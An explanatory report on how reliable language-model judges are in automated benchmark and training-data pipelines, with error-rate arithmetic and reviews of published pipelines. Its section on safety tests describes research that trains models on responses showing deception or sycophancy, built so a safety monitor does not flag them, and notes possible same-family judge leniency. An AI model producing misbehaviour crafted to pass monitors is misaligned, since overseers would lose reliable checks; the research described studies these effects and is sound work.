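# How reliable are language-model judges inside automated dataset synthesis, and how do their errors reach benchmarks?

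## How a model checks items while a dataset is being built

A benchmark is a set of questions with stored answers that developers use to compare language models. Experts or paid annotators used to write most benchmarks by hand. Many newer ones, and much training data, come from automated dataset synthesis, in which a program gives documents or web pages to a language model and the model writes the questions and answers. Models make mistakes, so the program also sends each draft to a judge, which is a language model that assesses text against stated criteria. The judge may be a different model or the same one with a new prompt. A judge check is a step in which the judge's verdict decides whether a draft is kept, sent back for repair or dropped.

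An item is one question with its answer key, the answer the dataset stores as correct. An item is sound if its question is clear and its answer key is the only correct answer. Otherwise the item is faulty, and a benchmark that contains it may mark correct answers wrong.

Builders rely on judges mainly because of cost and scale. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early paper on the practice, lists two benefits, scalability and explainability, the latter because a judge writes out reasons along with its scores. Human labelling is slower. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) estimated that labelling the feedback five models had written on 366 student programs took 200 person-hours. *ClaimDB* (2026), a benchmark for checking claims against databases, began with 64,000 examples, far too many to label by hand, so its builders used a panel of three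 models. A pipeline without human labour can also be rerun whenever its generator or verifier improves, which *RankJudge* (2026) gives as a reason for fully synthetic construction. The same paper notes that older benchmarks also contain errors, including in roughly 6% of questions in heavily used parts of the general-knowledge test MMLU.

Questions about the web can also leak. Once a question and its answer are online, later models may learn both during training and answer from memory. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore built the questions in *EvoBrowseComp* around facts that appeared after 1 January 2026, and automated the pipeline so that they could replace old questions with new ones. However, one build took about 40,000 GPU hours, and they plan to repeat it only once a year.

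### One question, from entity to publication

Pipelines that generate search questions, which a model must answer by browsing the web, mostly follow similar steps. The example below is invented, including its people, bridges and medal.

The program first chooses an entity, here Ines Korvald, a little-known bridge engineer with a short encyclopedia page. Her name will be the answer key. The program then gathers connected facts. *DeepDive* (2025) does this with a random walk through a knowledge graph, a database of entities joined by relations, while *OpenSeeker* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2026) starts from one web page and follows its links. Relation extraction turns the text into statements of the form "entity A has relation R to entity B". The model produces three about Korvald: she studied under Piet Lammers, she designed the Tarn Street footbridge, which opened in 1961, and she received the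 Aldous Medal in 1974.

The judge first decides whether the source supports each fact. For example, a statement might say that Korvald won the medal when the page says Korvald was only shortlisted and somebody else won. If the judge passes that statement, every later step builds on a false fact and the answer key may be wrong. Rejecting a true fact does less damage, because the program can draw another. Facts from databases need this check as much as facts from prose. According to the *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), entries in knowledge graphs are often lossy and sometimes out of date, and its pipeline runs an extra search on every link before writing a question. Wang and colleagues require two independent sources for each new fact, besides the original page. Cho and Lee (2026), in *RARE*, also reject fragments such as "The merger was announced", which may be true but leaves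 out the companies and the date.

Suppose now that Korvald did win the medal. A single search would answer a question that named Lammers, the bridge and the year, so the pipeline applies obfuscation, replacing names, dates and other searchable details with vaguer descriptions. *EG-GRPO* (2026) describes the aim as hiding the intermediate entities behind clues while keeping the factual links between them. Lammers becomes "a man better known for his lighthouses", 1961 becomes "the early 1960s", and the medal becomes one that "carries a canal builder's name".

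To check whether a clue is obscure enough, the pipeline gives it to a model, often with a search engine, and sees whether the model can name the entity. *LoHoSearch* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also tests all the clues about an entity together, since clues that are safe separately can identify it in combination. If the judge accepts a clue that is too obvious, the item is easy but still valid. Rejecting a clue that was already obscure enough can do more harm, because the pipeline then makes it vaguer and it may fit more than one entity. For example, more bridges opened in "the 1960s" than in "the early 1960s". *Search More, Think Less* (2026) includes a check for clues that are too vague, in which a model receives only the description and has to work out which entity it fits.

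A model then writes the question: "An engineer studied under a man better known for his lighthouses, designed a footbridge that opened in the early 1960s, and in the next decade received a medal that carries a canal builder's name. Who is the engineer?" The judge checks the question against the list of facts for omissions, additions and distortions. If the writing model had dropped the footbridge, the question would fit every student of Lammers who won the medal in those years, and a judge that missed the omission would let through an item with several right answers. Cho and Lee also reject a question that needs only some of the facts it is supposed to combine. Such a question can have a correct answer key but doesn't test what its builders claim.

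The checks so far compare one text with another. A separate check establishes whether the answer meets every condition in the real world. A judge with search tools starts from Korvald's name and looks up the teacher, the bridge and the medal in turn. This is the last good chance to find a false fact from the extraction step. If the judge misses it, a tested model that identifies the real medallist gets no credit. Du and colleagues use a less demanding check: they give a model the collected facts and discard the question if the model cannot reach the answer in the key. This catches faulty reasoning but not false facts, because a false fact in the collection would lead the model to the same wrong answer as the key.

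Answer uniqueness, the property that only the answer key satisfies every condition, is harder to establish. Lammers might have had another student, Jonas Reth, whose footbridge opened in 1963 and who won the medal in 1978. Reth would be as good an answer as Korvald, yet he would not appear in the pipeline's records. A judge would have to rule out everyone else to confirm uniqueness, so builders have several models attempt the question and then examine the answers that differ from the key. Wang and colleagues discard a question when more than 80% of 18 attempts give the same answer and it differs from the key. Under that rule, they would keep the Korvald question if half the attempts answered Korvald and half answered Reth.

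The judge also checks that the question is clearly worded. For example, "in the next decade" could mean the 1970s or the ten years after the bridge opened, so a model may be marked wrong for a reasonable reading. This check conflicts somewhat with obfuscation. *EvoBrowseComp* instructs the question writer to be moderately vague but lists vague scope as a reason to fail the wording check. The judge has to distinguish deliberate from accidental vagueness using only the question and the answer.

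The last check is whether the question is hard. A difficulty filter drops the questions that a chosen model answers correctly. *DeepDive* uses a strong model with basic search for this, and Du and colleagues use one without any tools, which removes questions it can answer from memory. The model only tries to answer the question, without judging its quality, and the pipeline compares its answer with the key. If the key is wrong, a model that finds the true answer appears to fail, so the question looks hard and the item stays. Items that pass the filter go into the published dataset, in some projects after people have read them and in others directly.

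### Keep rate and catch rate

A judge can reject a sound item or pass a faulty one, so describing its reliability takes two rates. The keep rate is the share of sound items that the judge passes, and the catch rate is the share of faulty items that it rejects. The counts below come from an invented example in which a judge checks 1,000 items, 80 of them faulty.

| | Judge passes | Judge rejects | Total |
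|---|---|---|---|
| Sound items | 900 | 20 | 920 |
| Faulty items | 60 | 20 | 80 |

The judge keeps 900 of the 920 sound items, a keep rate of about 98%, and catches 20 of the 80 faulty ones, a catch rate of 25%. Its overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 920 out of 1,000, or 92%. A program that passed every item without reading it would also score 92%, because 920 of the items are sound. The judge removes 40 items, half of them sound, and 60 of the 960 that remain are faulty.

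These proportions are realistic. Jain and colleagues had 14 models judge feedback on student programs and found that most accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so overall accuracy stayed high even though most models missed most of it. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice questions, reports a similar gap for SAQUET, one of its baseline tools. On one set of questions, SAQUET's accuracy was 0.93, but its F1 score, which combines the share of flaws it found with the share of its flags that were correct, was only 0.52.

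Builders can keep fewer bad items if they accept losing more good ones. The *ClaimDB* panel favors losing good claims over keeping bad ones, and it removed about 14% of the benchmark. In a trial against human labels, it discarded all four claims that people would have removed. This 100% catch rate rests on only four claims, and a panel that caught only half of all faulty claims would still catch all four about one time in sixteen.

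Researchers differ in which class they call "positive", so anyone comparing papers has to check. Jain and colleagues use "valid", so their true positive rate is the keep rate and their true negative rate is the catch rate. Cho and Lee use "fail", so their recall is the catch rate. A true positive rate of 90% can therefore mean that a judge keeps nine in ten sound items or that it catches nine in ten faulty ones.

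Cho and Lee's figures also show how the choice of sample affects a judge's measured accuracy. Researchers in language processing re-judged 240 extracted facts, half of which the judge had passed and half of which it had failed. Of the 77 facts the researchers considered faulty, the judge had failed 69, a catch rate of 89.6%. Of the 163 they considered sound, it had passed 112, a keep rate of about 69%. These rates would apply to the whole pipeline only if the judge failed half of all the facts it checked. In the sample, 6.7% of the facts it passed were faulty, compared with 57.5% of those it failed. If it passed 90% of all facts and those two shares stayed the same, its catch rate would be about 49% and its keep rate about 95%.

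### Graders and oracles

The term "LLM-as-a-judge" covers both the model that admits items to a dataset and the model that later grades the answers of tested models, so the two are easy to confuse. *LoHoSearch* uses DeepSeek-V3.2 for checks during question generation, and GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-32B to grade answers. The same model can also have more than one role. In *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science*, Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues (2026) used Nemotron 3 Super both on the panel that admitted items and as the grader. They also tested OSS 120b, another member of that panel.

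A grader's mistakes are easier to correct than a wrong answer key. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how to adjust a score for grading mistakes by estimating the grader's two error rates from a sample of human-labeled answers. Researchers can also run a better grader over the same answers. Neither remedy helps with a wrong answer key if the grader treats the key as correct, and the grading prompt in *EvoBrowseComp* forbids the grader from solving the problem again.

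Some checks need no judge because they have an oracle, the software-testing term for a mechanical procedure that decides correctness, such as running a program against its tests or comparing two strings. (Du and colleagues use "oracle setting" differently, for a trial in which the model receives the relevant facts.) Ballı (2026) argues in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* that whether an oracle exists depends on how the builder made the item. If a program makes a wrong answer by changing a number in a correct sentence, comparing the two sentences shows whether the change took place. But when a model writes the wrong answer freely, a person or a model has to read it, because a comparison can't distinguish a usable wrong answer from a broken fragment.

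Most pipelines combine checks by ordinary code with checks by a model. Schroeder and colleagues use code to remove near-duplicates and enforce a reading level, then leave accuracy to their panel. Zhao and colleagues can partly test even uniqueness with code, which searches the knowledge graph for any other entity that fits the same pattern of links. For Korvald, the search would find Reth only if the graph contained his links. It also tests the links in the graph rather than the finished question, whose English is vaguer. Zhao and colleagues therefore check uniqueness again after the question has its final wording, using search agents and a model's verdict.

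## Which checks published pipelines leave to a model

Published pipelines mostly use a model for the checks that code can't do. If a project involves people, they usually read a sample at the end. The papers differ more in the evidence they give that the model's judgments are reliable than in how they divide these checks.

Most of the pipelines below build training data, where a wrong answer key gives the model one misleading example among thousands and the developers can at least see whether the model improves. In a test, a faulty item can change scores directly, and later results may not expose it. The two kinds of dataset overlap. *Iris* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) trained search agents partly on questions from the LoHoSearch benchmark, and *GraphWalker* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) built both a training set and a test.

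### Search questions

*DeepDive* builds each question from a random walk between linked entities. Code performs the walk and allows only entities with four to eight outgoing links, because very well-connected ones make answers predictable. At each step, a model picks the candidate that best fits the path so far. After five to nine steps, an attribute of the last entity becomes the answer key. Gemini 2.5 Pro then obscures the details along the path and writes the question. GPT-4o with basic search tries to answer it four times, and the pipeline discards the question if any attempt succeeds.

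The paper argues that the answers are correct because facts in a knowledge graph are traceable and objective. This argument applies to the path only until Gemini rewrites it. Once a date has become a range, the question may fit other entities. The pipeline goes straight from obfuscation to the difficulty filter, which would not detect a wrong answer key.

In a side study in the same paper, people made this decision. Annotators working with OpenAI's o3 model wrote 3,272 questions and discarded any that o3 answered incorrectly or that had several plausible answers. A model trained on these questions scored 22.2% on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, compared with 15.3% for one trained on the automated set. Better answer keys may explain part of the gain, but the annotators also modeled their questions on BrowseComp's topics, so their training set resembled the test more closely.

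*Iris* uses almost the same two tests as Du and colleagues. A reference model must fail the question from memory, then give the answer in the key when it has the collected facts. Du and colleagues rely on real web pages to make those facts accurate, although a model still extracts them. According to *Iris*, the second test also discards questions with more than one answer, but it can only detect other answers that are in the graph, and the graph for Korvald might not include Jonas Reth. *Iris* also requires the rewriting step to replace names only with descriptions that identify their entities uniquely, but neither test checks whether it did.

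*Marco DeepResearch* (Zhu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) searches directly for second answers to a question. A generator model starts with two or three obscured conditions that the answer must meet. An attacker model then looks for a different entity that meets them all. If it finds one, a third model adds a condition to exclude that entity, and the attacker tries again, for at most ten rounds. The loop ends successfully when the attacker finds nothing and the question has enough conditions.

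Zhu and colleagues argue that every new condition removes some rival answers, so the final set gives high confidence in uniqueness. Conditions do remove rivals if each one excludes the rival it was written for. But the loop stops when the attacker fails to find a rival, and the attacker may have missed one that is obscure. After the loop ends, the pipeline turns the conditions into a natural-language question and obscures key entities again if they reveal too much. The published question can therefore be vaguer than the conditions the attacker tested.

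The team reviewed 100 finished samples by hand and found a clear mismatch between question and answer in fewer than 10. If the count was nine, the error rate in the whole dataset could plausibly be from about 5% to 16%. The true rate of faulty items may be higher than that, because a reviewer comparing a question with its answer key could miss that a second answer is also valid. The team reviewed only items that had passed, so the results can't be used to calculate what share of all items were kept or what share of faulty items were caught.

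Another developer has since filtered some of these datasets again. The company Reflection, in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), describes taking search questions from both OpenSeeker and *DeepDive* for its own training. A model received each question with its key and judged whether the key was valid. The team also sampled several attempts at each question and looked for answers that recurred. A model then compared the common alternative with the key, and the team dropped the question in three cases:

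- The model preferred the alternative.
- Neither answer met the conditions, which suggests that the question contradicts itself.
- Both answers met the conditions, which suggests that the question is underspecified.

This is stricter than the 80% rule in *EvoBrowseComp*, because a judge would examine Reth's claim even if only half the attempts named him. But the judge still has to recognize that both answers fit. The report does not give the number of questions removed at this step.

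The same pipeline's difficulty filter depends on this judge. It keeps a question if a strong model's success rate exceeds a weak model's by at least 12.5 percentage points, or if the weak model never succeeds. The second condition admits questions that neither model ever gets right. Some of those will be very hard and some will have a wrong answer key, so the check on the key has to separate them.

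Disagreement with an answer key can also expose errors in finished tests. One question in BrowseComp-ZH, a Chinese-language search benchmark, depends on Sansa Stark's second marriage in *Game of Thrones*. The key gives Lannister, but the agent in *Iris* answered Bolton. The team checked the plot and found that Stark married a Lannister first and a Bolton second, so the agent had lost a point for a correct answer.

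Xu and colleagues filter questions by a judge's scores instead of a solver's answers. Code draws a path through a knowledge graph, Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a question about it, and GPT-4o-mini rates how completely the question covers the path, how relevant it is to the path and how coherent it is. The pipeline drops questions whose average score is below 9 out of 10. Averaging can hide a serious fault, since a question with 7 for completeness passes if the other two scores are 10.

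Their evidence for the filter is a training experiment. On CWQ, a benchmark of multi-step questions about a knowledge graph, a model trained with the filter answered 68.3% of questions correctly, compared with 46.2% without it. On the simpler WebQSP benchmark, removing the filter lowered the score from 82.0% to 55.6%, below the 68.4% that the untrained model achieved with the same tools. The filter evidently removes something harmful, but it may still pass many faulty questions or discard many sound ones, and the experiment doesn't measure either.

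Xu and colleagues had people audit a sample of each reasoning type in their 1,766-question test, but did not report how many questions the auditors read or how many failed. The auditors checked that each question was answerable from its path, that the answer key agreed with the path and that the question did not give the answer away. These checks did not cover whether each question had only one correct answer. One audited example asks who composed the music for a film about the island group where a certain language family is spoken. The wording does not limit the question to one film, so the composer of any other film about those islands would also fit.

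### Tasks for agents

An agent, a model that works through a task with tools, often produces something that code can test. For command-line tasks, *Beam Model Technical Report* requires that a reference solution earn full marks in all five runs and that doing nothing score zero in all five. These oracle checks catch broken environments and tests that pass everything. They can't show whether the instructions mention everything needed to pass the tests, so a judge applies more than 15 further checks. Expert annotators measured how well those checks worked and looked for verdicts that departed from their intent, but the report gives no rates from this comparison.

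For software tasks, the Beam team set the judge to reject readily. In one round, the team applied three criteria, with three separate model calls for each, and removed a task after a single valid negative verdict. This should raise the catch rate and lower the keep rate, which was reasonable because the team began with several million tasks and wanted about one million. The team also hid the reference solution from the judge. With the solution in its input, the judge might have rated unclear instructions as clear.

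Another judge in this pipeline looks for instructions that permit several reasonable programs when the tests accept only some of them. Where practical, it writes an alternative program that follows the instructions and runs the tests on it. If the tests reject the program, the team has a concrete case to inspect as well as the judge's opinion. That case is evidence of a mismatch only if the judge is right that the program follows the instructions.

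Checks done in code also make mistakes. The Beam team found that a standard program for comparing mathematical answers mishandled some notation, such as "sqrt(13)" for a square root. On science questions, the team's model judges were inconsistent about whether 3.51 m/s or 351 cm/s matched an answer key of 3.5 m/s. The team rewrote such questions to specify the precision and units, which left less to the judge.

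Reports, spreadsheets and presentations usually can't be checked with a simple test. For these, a model wrote each task and its scoring criteria, and the task then had to pass eight checks by code and nine by a judge model. The writing model could revise the task for up to ten rounds in response to the judge's comments. Revision can fix real faults, but each round also gives a faulty task another chance to pass by mistake.

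The writer and the judge came from the same model family, so the team had a different model family vote on the tasks that had passed. Only about 42% of them passed this second vote. The first judge may have been lenient toward work by its own family, or the second may have rejected many sound tasks. The two also applied different criteria. Measuring how much each of these contributed would require human labels or some other independent check.

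*From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) relies more heavily on one model. It builds training data for agents that delegate work to subagents and must decide which tools and files each subagent may use. It starts from Agent Skills, which are packages of written procedures for particular kinds of work. GLM-5.2 turns a Skill into a task and a step-by-step procedure, then carries out the task by delegating parts of it. GLM-5.2 also judges the resulting trajectory (the full record of what the agents did), but it doesn't receive the procedure when judging.

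The pipeline produced 4,413 trajectories and kept 2,871, or 65%. The most common reason for rejection was an incorrect or incomplete result, which the judge found in 895 trajectories. To be kept, a trajectory had to complete the task, stay within the permissions assigned, make proper use of the Skill and read like normal problem solving. None of these criteria covers whether the permissions were wider than the work required, although the dataset is meant to teach agents to grant no more than necessary. The written procedure was supposed to keep permissions within that limit, but it was not given to the judge.

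### Why agreement between two models is not accuracy

To support its judge, *From Procedures to Permissions* compares GLM-5.2 with GPT-6 Sol on 100 trajectories. Both models received the same material and criteria, and their verdicts agreed on 91 trajectories.

The two models gave the same verdict on 91 of the 100 trajectories and opposite verdicts on the other nine. One model was wrong on each of those nine, so they made at least nine mistakes in 200 verdicts, and their average accuracy was at most 95.5%. The agreement figure sets no useful lower limit on accuracy, because both models could have been wrong on any number of the 91.

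Two hypothetical cases show that models can agree equally often but differ in accuracy. If each model were right 95% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on about 91% of trajectories. Suppose instead that both models wrongly pass 20 of the 100 trajectories because they miss a flaw, both judge another 71 correctly, and they disagree on the remaining nine, with GLM-5.2 right on five of those. They would again agree on 91%, but GLM-5.2 would be right on only 76 of the 100.

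Both models could plausibly make the same mistakes because they worked from the same instructions, and neither was asked to look for faults that the criteria omit. Still, two judges that each passed 65% of trajectories at random would agree only about 55% of the time, so GLM-5.2 and GPT-6 Sol probably based their verdicts on many of the same features. The paper accurately describes the comparison as a measure of how sensitive the verdicts are to the choice of judge. It then takes the result as support for using the judge as a filter, which also requires assuming that the shared verdicts are mostly right.

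Human labels for the same 100 trajectories would provide a better test, because they would give estimates of both the keep rate and the catch rate. The team drew the sample before filtering, so it should contain both accepted and rejected trajectories.

### Tests of safety and alignment

Researchers have used models to write safety tests since at least 2022, when Perez and colleagues published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They generated 154 datasets with models and used model-based filtering for some. Crowdworkers rated the examples as highly relevant and agreed with 90–100% of the labels. Several of the newer pipelines lack this kind of human check on finished items.

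Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, ask whether one can predict that a training dataset will make a model misbehave. They measure the effect of training on 16 kinds of misbehavior, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A three-stage pipeline generates and filters 200 multiple-choice questions for each kind, and each question has exactly one option marked as misaligned. In one example, a user proposes putting all their savings into high-risk investments, and the misaligned option praises the idea.

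The measurements compare the same model before and after training, which protects them from some faulty questions. The error from a wrongly marked option cancels if the model picks that option equally often both times, but not if training changes how often the model picks it. For example, a model that became more careful might choose a defensible but wrongly marked answer more often and appear less aligned.

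A pipeline can remove ambiguous questions of this kind by rejecting any on which a frontier model picks the misaligned option too often, on the assumption that a well-behaved model would avoid that option unless it was defensible or mislabeled. But this rule also removes sound questions that reveal a real fault in the frontier model. If that model tends to flatter users, it will choose the flattering answer to many good sycophancy questions, and the filter will delete them. The finished test would then understate sycophancy in that model and in others with similar tendencies.

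The benchmark also needs training data that contains known faults, and models check that data too. GPT-4o writes a response that subtly shows one kind of misbehavior. GPT-5 must confirm that the misbehavior is there, and GPT-5 acting as a safety monitor must not flag the response as unsafe. The second check tends to raise the share of wrongly confirmed responses in the data, because the monitor is unlikely to flag a harmless response but will flag some that do misbehave.

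When Chen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on these datasets, each one had its strongest effect on the misbehavior it was meant to contain. So each dataset as a whole contains the intended misbehavior, though an unknown share of the individual responses may not.

Chen and colleagues call their multiple-choice questions a proxy for open-ended behavior, and one of their experiments gives reason for caution. After they removed suspicious examples from UltraChat, a collection of conversations used for training, models trained on the remainder usually chose fewer misaligned options. But the same models showed little advantage in an audit with Petri, Anthropic's tool for probing how models behave in conversation. The questions may measure something narrower than open-ended behavior, or the audit may have missed small differences.

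### Grounds for trusting the judge

The table compares ten checks. Where a pipeline tests questions by having a model answer them, the judge column lists that model, because its answer decides whether the item stays. The table also includes a pipeline from Amiruddin's *Benchmarking and Standardization of Evaluation Protocols*, which runs nine judge checks on each test item and repairs or rewrites the item if it fails any of them.

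| Pipeline | Builds | Model and its task | Rule for keeping an item | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepDive* | Training data | GPT-4o with search answers the question | All four attempts fail | Scores of models trained on the data |
| Du and colleagues | Training data | A strong base model answers with and without the facts | Fails from memory, succeeds with the facts | Scores of the trained model |
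| *Iris* | Training data | A reference model answers, and a judge compares its answer with the key | Fails from memory, succeeds with the facts | Scores of the trained models |
| Zhu and colleagues | Training data | An attacker looks for other valid answers | No rival found, enough conditions | People reviewed 100 items; fewer than 10% had clear mismatches |
| Xu and colleagues | Training data | GPT-4o-mini scores three qualities | Average of at least 9 out of 10 | Scores fall when the filter is removed |
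| *Beam Model Technical Report*, search questions | Training data | An unnamed model assesses the key and common alternatives | Key valid, no equal or better alternative | None stated for this judge |
| *Beam Model Technical Report*, office tasks | Training data | A second model family looks for five kinds of defect | Majority of three votes | The judge is from a different family than the writer |
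| *From Procedures to Permissions* | Training data | GLM-5.2 judges the trajectory | Meets all four criteria | 91% agreement with GPT-6 Sol on 100 trajectories |
| Chen and colleagues, faulty responses | Data used in a test | GPT-5 confirms the fault and acts as monitor | Fault confirmed, monitor raises no objection | Training on the data produces the intended misbehavior |
| Amiruddin | Tests | Judges apply nine sets of criteria | Passes all nine | Closer match with human raters, no figures in the abstract |

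The last column contains no keep rates or catch rates. Human labels can supply both if people assess rejected items as well as accepted ones, as Cho and Lee's researchers did for *RARE*. Reading only finished items, as Zhu and colleagues did, gives an estimate of the residual error rate, the share of faulty items left after all checks, which may be what a user of the dataset most wants to know. The estimate is only as accurate as the reading, though, and an item can look plausible even when it relies on a false fact or has a second answer that nobody has looked up.

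Improvement after training is the most common evidence in the table, and it is more useful for judging training data than for judging tests. It is more convincing with a suitable comparison. For example, *From Procedures to Permissions* reports that results worsened when random selection replaced the judge's choices, so the benefit didn't come only from having fewer examples.

The choice of measure can also affect the conclusion. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to recognize harmful requests. They used a judge among other cleaning methods, but their reported cleaning results come from a statistical method that drops examples the model persistently fails to learn. F1, a measure of accuracy, rose on all four test sets, but a measure of how well the model ranks harmful requests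 above harmless ones fell on two of them.

Some builders limit what a judge can do when they have no measure of its errors. *Iris* uses a second judge to exclude poor steps from otherwise successful search records, based on criteria that a model wrote from examples without human involvement. A step that looks wasteful may have been sensible exploration, so the judge can exclude at most 10% of the steps in any record. This cap limits the damage from wrong rejections, but it also means the pipeline keeps some bad steps when they make up more than 10% of a record.

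## How judge errors carry through to benchmark scores

If builders did measure a judge's keep rate and catch rate, they could use them with the share of drafts that were faulty to calculate how many faulty items reach the dataset. The same arithmetic applies to chains of checks, difficulty filters and the scores of tested models.

### What one check leaves behind

Let e be the share of drafts that are faulty, k the keep rate and c the catch rate. The judge passes two groups of drafts: the faulty ones it misses, which make up e(1 − c) of the total, and the sound ones it keeps, which make up (1 − e)k. The residual error rate, r, is the first amount divided by the sum of both:

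r = e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)k]

Suppose a model writes 1,000 drafts and 200 are faulty. A judge with a keep rate of 96% passes 768 of the 800 sound drafts. If its catch rate is 25%, it also passes 150 faulty ones, so 16.3% of the 918 remaining items are faulty. These keep and catch rates are close to what Jain and colleagues measured for most of their judges. If the catch rate is 90% instead, only 20 faulty drafts pass, and about 2.5% of the remaining items are faulty.

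The drafts start with 0.25 faulty items for each sound one. The check multiplies that ratio by (1 − c)/k, which is 0.78 for the weaker judge and 0.10 for the stronger one. If k and c add up to 100%, the multiplier is 1 and the check changes only the size of the dataset. Passing 75% of drafts at random would have this result, with a keep rate of 75% and a catch rate of 25%. If the sum is below 100%, the check increases the ratio of faulty to sound items.

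The table shows residual error rates for a keep rate of 96%.

| Faulty drafts | Catch rate 25% | Catch rate 50% | Catch rate 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.9% | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 16.3% | 11.5% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 43.9% | 34.2% | 9.4% |

With a weak judge, the quality of the dataset depends mostly on the model that writes the drafts.

The formula assumes the pipeline drops whatever the judge rejects. Repairing rejected drafts and judging them again lets more faults through. Suppose the judge catches 90% of faults, half of all revisions succeed, and the judge's mistakes in different rounds are unrelated. After ten rounds, about 18% of the faulty drafts will have entered the dataset uncorrected, compared with 10% if the pipeline dropped every rejected draft. The increase is smaller if the judge recognizes the same fault every time.

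### Several checks in a row

A builder with a weak judge might add a second one and keep only the items that both pass. If each judge passes 96% of sound items and catches 25% of faulty ones, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will pass 56% of faulty items (0.75 × 0.75) and 92% of sound ones. When 20% of drafts are faulty, adding the second judge lowers the error rate among the kept items from 16.3% to 13.2%. Getting it below 5% would take seven such judges, which together would reject about a quarter of the sound items.

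If both judges pass exactly the same items, however, the second check removes nothing and the rate stays at 16.3%. Real judges are somewhere between these two cases. To measure where, Kohli (2026, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) gave 1,000 pairs of sentences to nine models from seven developers. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, which resembles checking an extracted fact against its source. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators.

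All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their mistakes had been unrelated, fewer than one such pair would have been likely. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Kohli converts this into a number of effective votes, the number of independent judges whose average verdict would be equally informative:

effective votes = n / [1 + (n − 1) × average correlation]

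For nine judges the result is 2.2, and with the same correlation it could not exceed 2.6 however many judges were added. Even when all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong about 9% of the time. The sample deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so some of these errors are defensible readings. Kohli found similar figures in a different task, choosing the better of two responses.

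Judges on other panels also share errors. *SynthAVE* (2026), which describes a pipeline that labels shopping data with models, estimates that its 21 judges, each a different combination of model and prompt, were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. It estimates that ten open-weight judges were worth 3.5 independent ones.

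The residual error rate of a chain can be calculated using the correlation between judges' errors, but not directly from the number of effective votes, because panels usually vote, whereas a chain rejects an item as soon as one judge does. Suppose two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.39 on faulty items and also on sound ones. If each judge has a 25% catch rate, the residual error rate is 14.5%, about midway between the independent and identical cases. The correlation increases the error rate proportionally much more if each judge has a 90% catch rate. Together, the judges would miss 1% of faulty items if their errors were independent, but they miss about 4.5% with the correlation, which raises the residual error rate from 0.3% to 1.2%.

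A panel can also let a few judges reject an item. Jain and colleagues tried various rules for 14 judges and did best by rejecting feedback whenever at least four judges called it invalid. This rule had a keep rate of 95.5% and a catch rate of 30.9%. If 20% of drafts were faulty, 15.3% of the kept drafts would be faulty, only one percentage point better than with the single weak judge. They also needed human labels to choose the threshold of four.

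### Sound items that the judge rejects

A builder can replace wrongly rejected items by generating more drafts, but this doesn't restore the original mix if the judge rejects some kinds of item more often than others. Suppose 700 of the 800 sound drafts are routine and 100 are difficult, and the judge keeps 99% of the routine ones but only 75% of the difficult ones. Its overall keep rate is still 96%, but the share of difficult items falls from 12.5% to 9.8%. After seven such checks that make their mistakes independently, the share would be 2%. The answer keys might all be right, but the benchmark would hardly test the difficult material.

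Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, found signs of this tilt while developing BenchMaker, a benchmark generator unrelated to the *BenchMarker* toolkit. They had OpenAI's o3-mini score the correctness of answer keys in MATH, a human-written set of mathematics problems, and assumed all the keys were right. The scores fell slightly as the problems became harder. The judge also wrote longer analyses for harder problems, and once the team controlled for length, difficulty no longer had a significant effect. The team suggests that a longer analysis gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. The correlations were weak, none stronger than −0.11, and if some of the harder problems have wrong keys, part of the drop in scores would be correct judging.

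The judge is most likely to wrongly reject items that it cannot solve or follow. The remaining benchmark may therefore be easier for models with the same strengths as the judge than for other models, even though no single item is faulty.

### How a difficulty filter concentrates faults

A difficulty filter favors questions that a chosen model, the solver, gets wrong. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 items have wrong answer keys, and that the solver answers 80% of the other 950 correctly but never matches a wrong key. The filter removes 760 of the correctly keyed items but keeps all 50 with wrong keys, because the solver appears to fail them. The share of items with wrong keys rises from 5% to about 21% (50 of 240).

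A better solver leaves a larger share of faulty items. One that answers 95% of sound items correctly leaves only about 47 of them, so about 51% of the surviving items are faulty. The builder would also need more than 10,000 candidates to get 1,000 questions. A solver that answered only 30% of the sound items correctly would raise the faulty share to just 7%.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) gives an equivalent formula, in which the faulty share among the survivors equals the original faulty share times the fraction of faulty items that survive, divided by the fraction of all items that survive. In the example with the 80% solver, this is 5% × 100% / 24%, or again about 21%. In Guo's test on labeled photographs, keeping only the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong raised the share of wrong labels from 11.1% to 61%.

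The residual error formula also applies to a difficulty filter. With an 80% solver, the filter has a keep rate of 20% and a catch rate of zero. These add up to far less than 100%, so the filter raises the faulty share. It can also reverse some or all of an earlier check's reduction in that share. If 20% of drafts are faulty and the judge catches 25% of them, 16.3% of items are faulty before the filter and 49% after it. If the judge catches 90%, the share goes from 2.5% to 11.5%.

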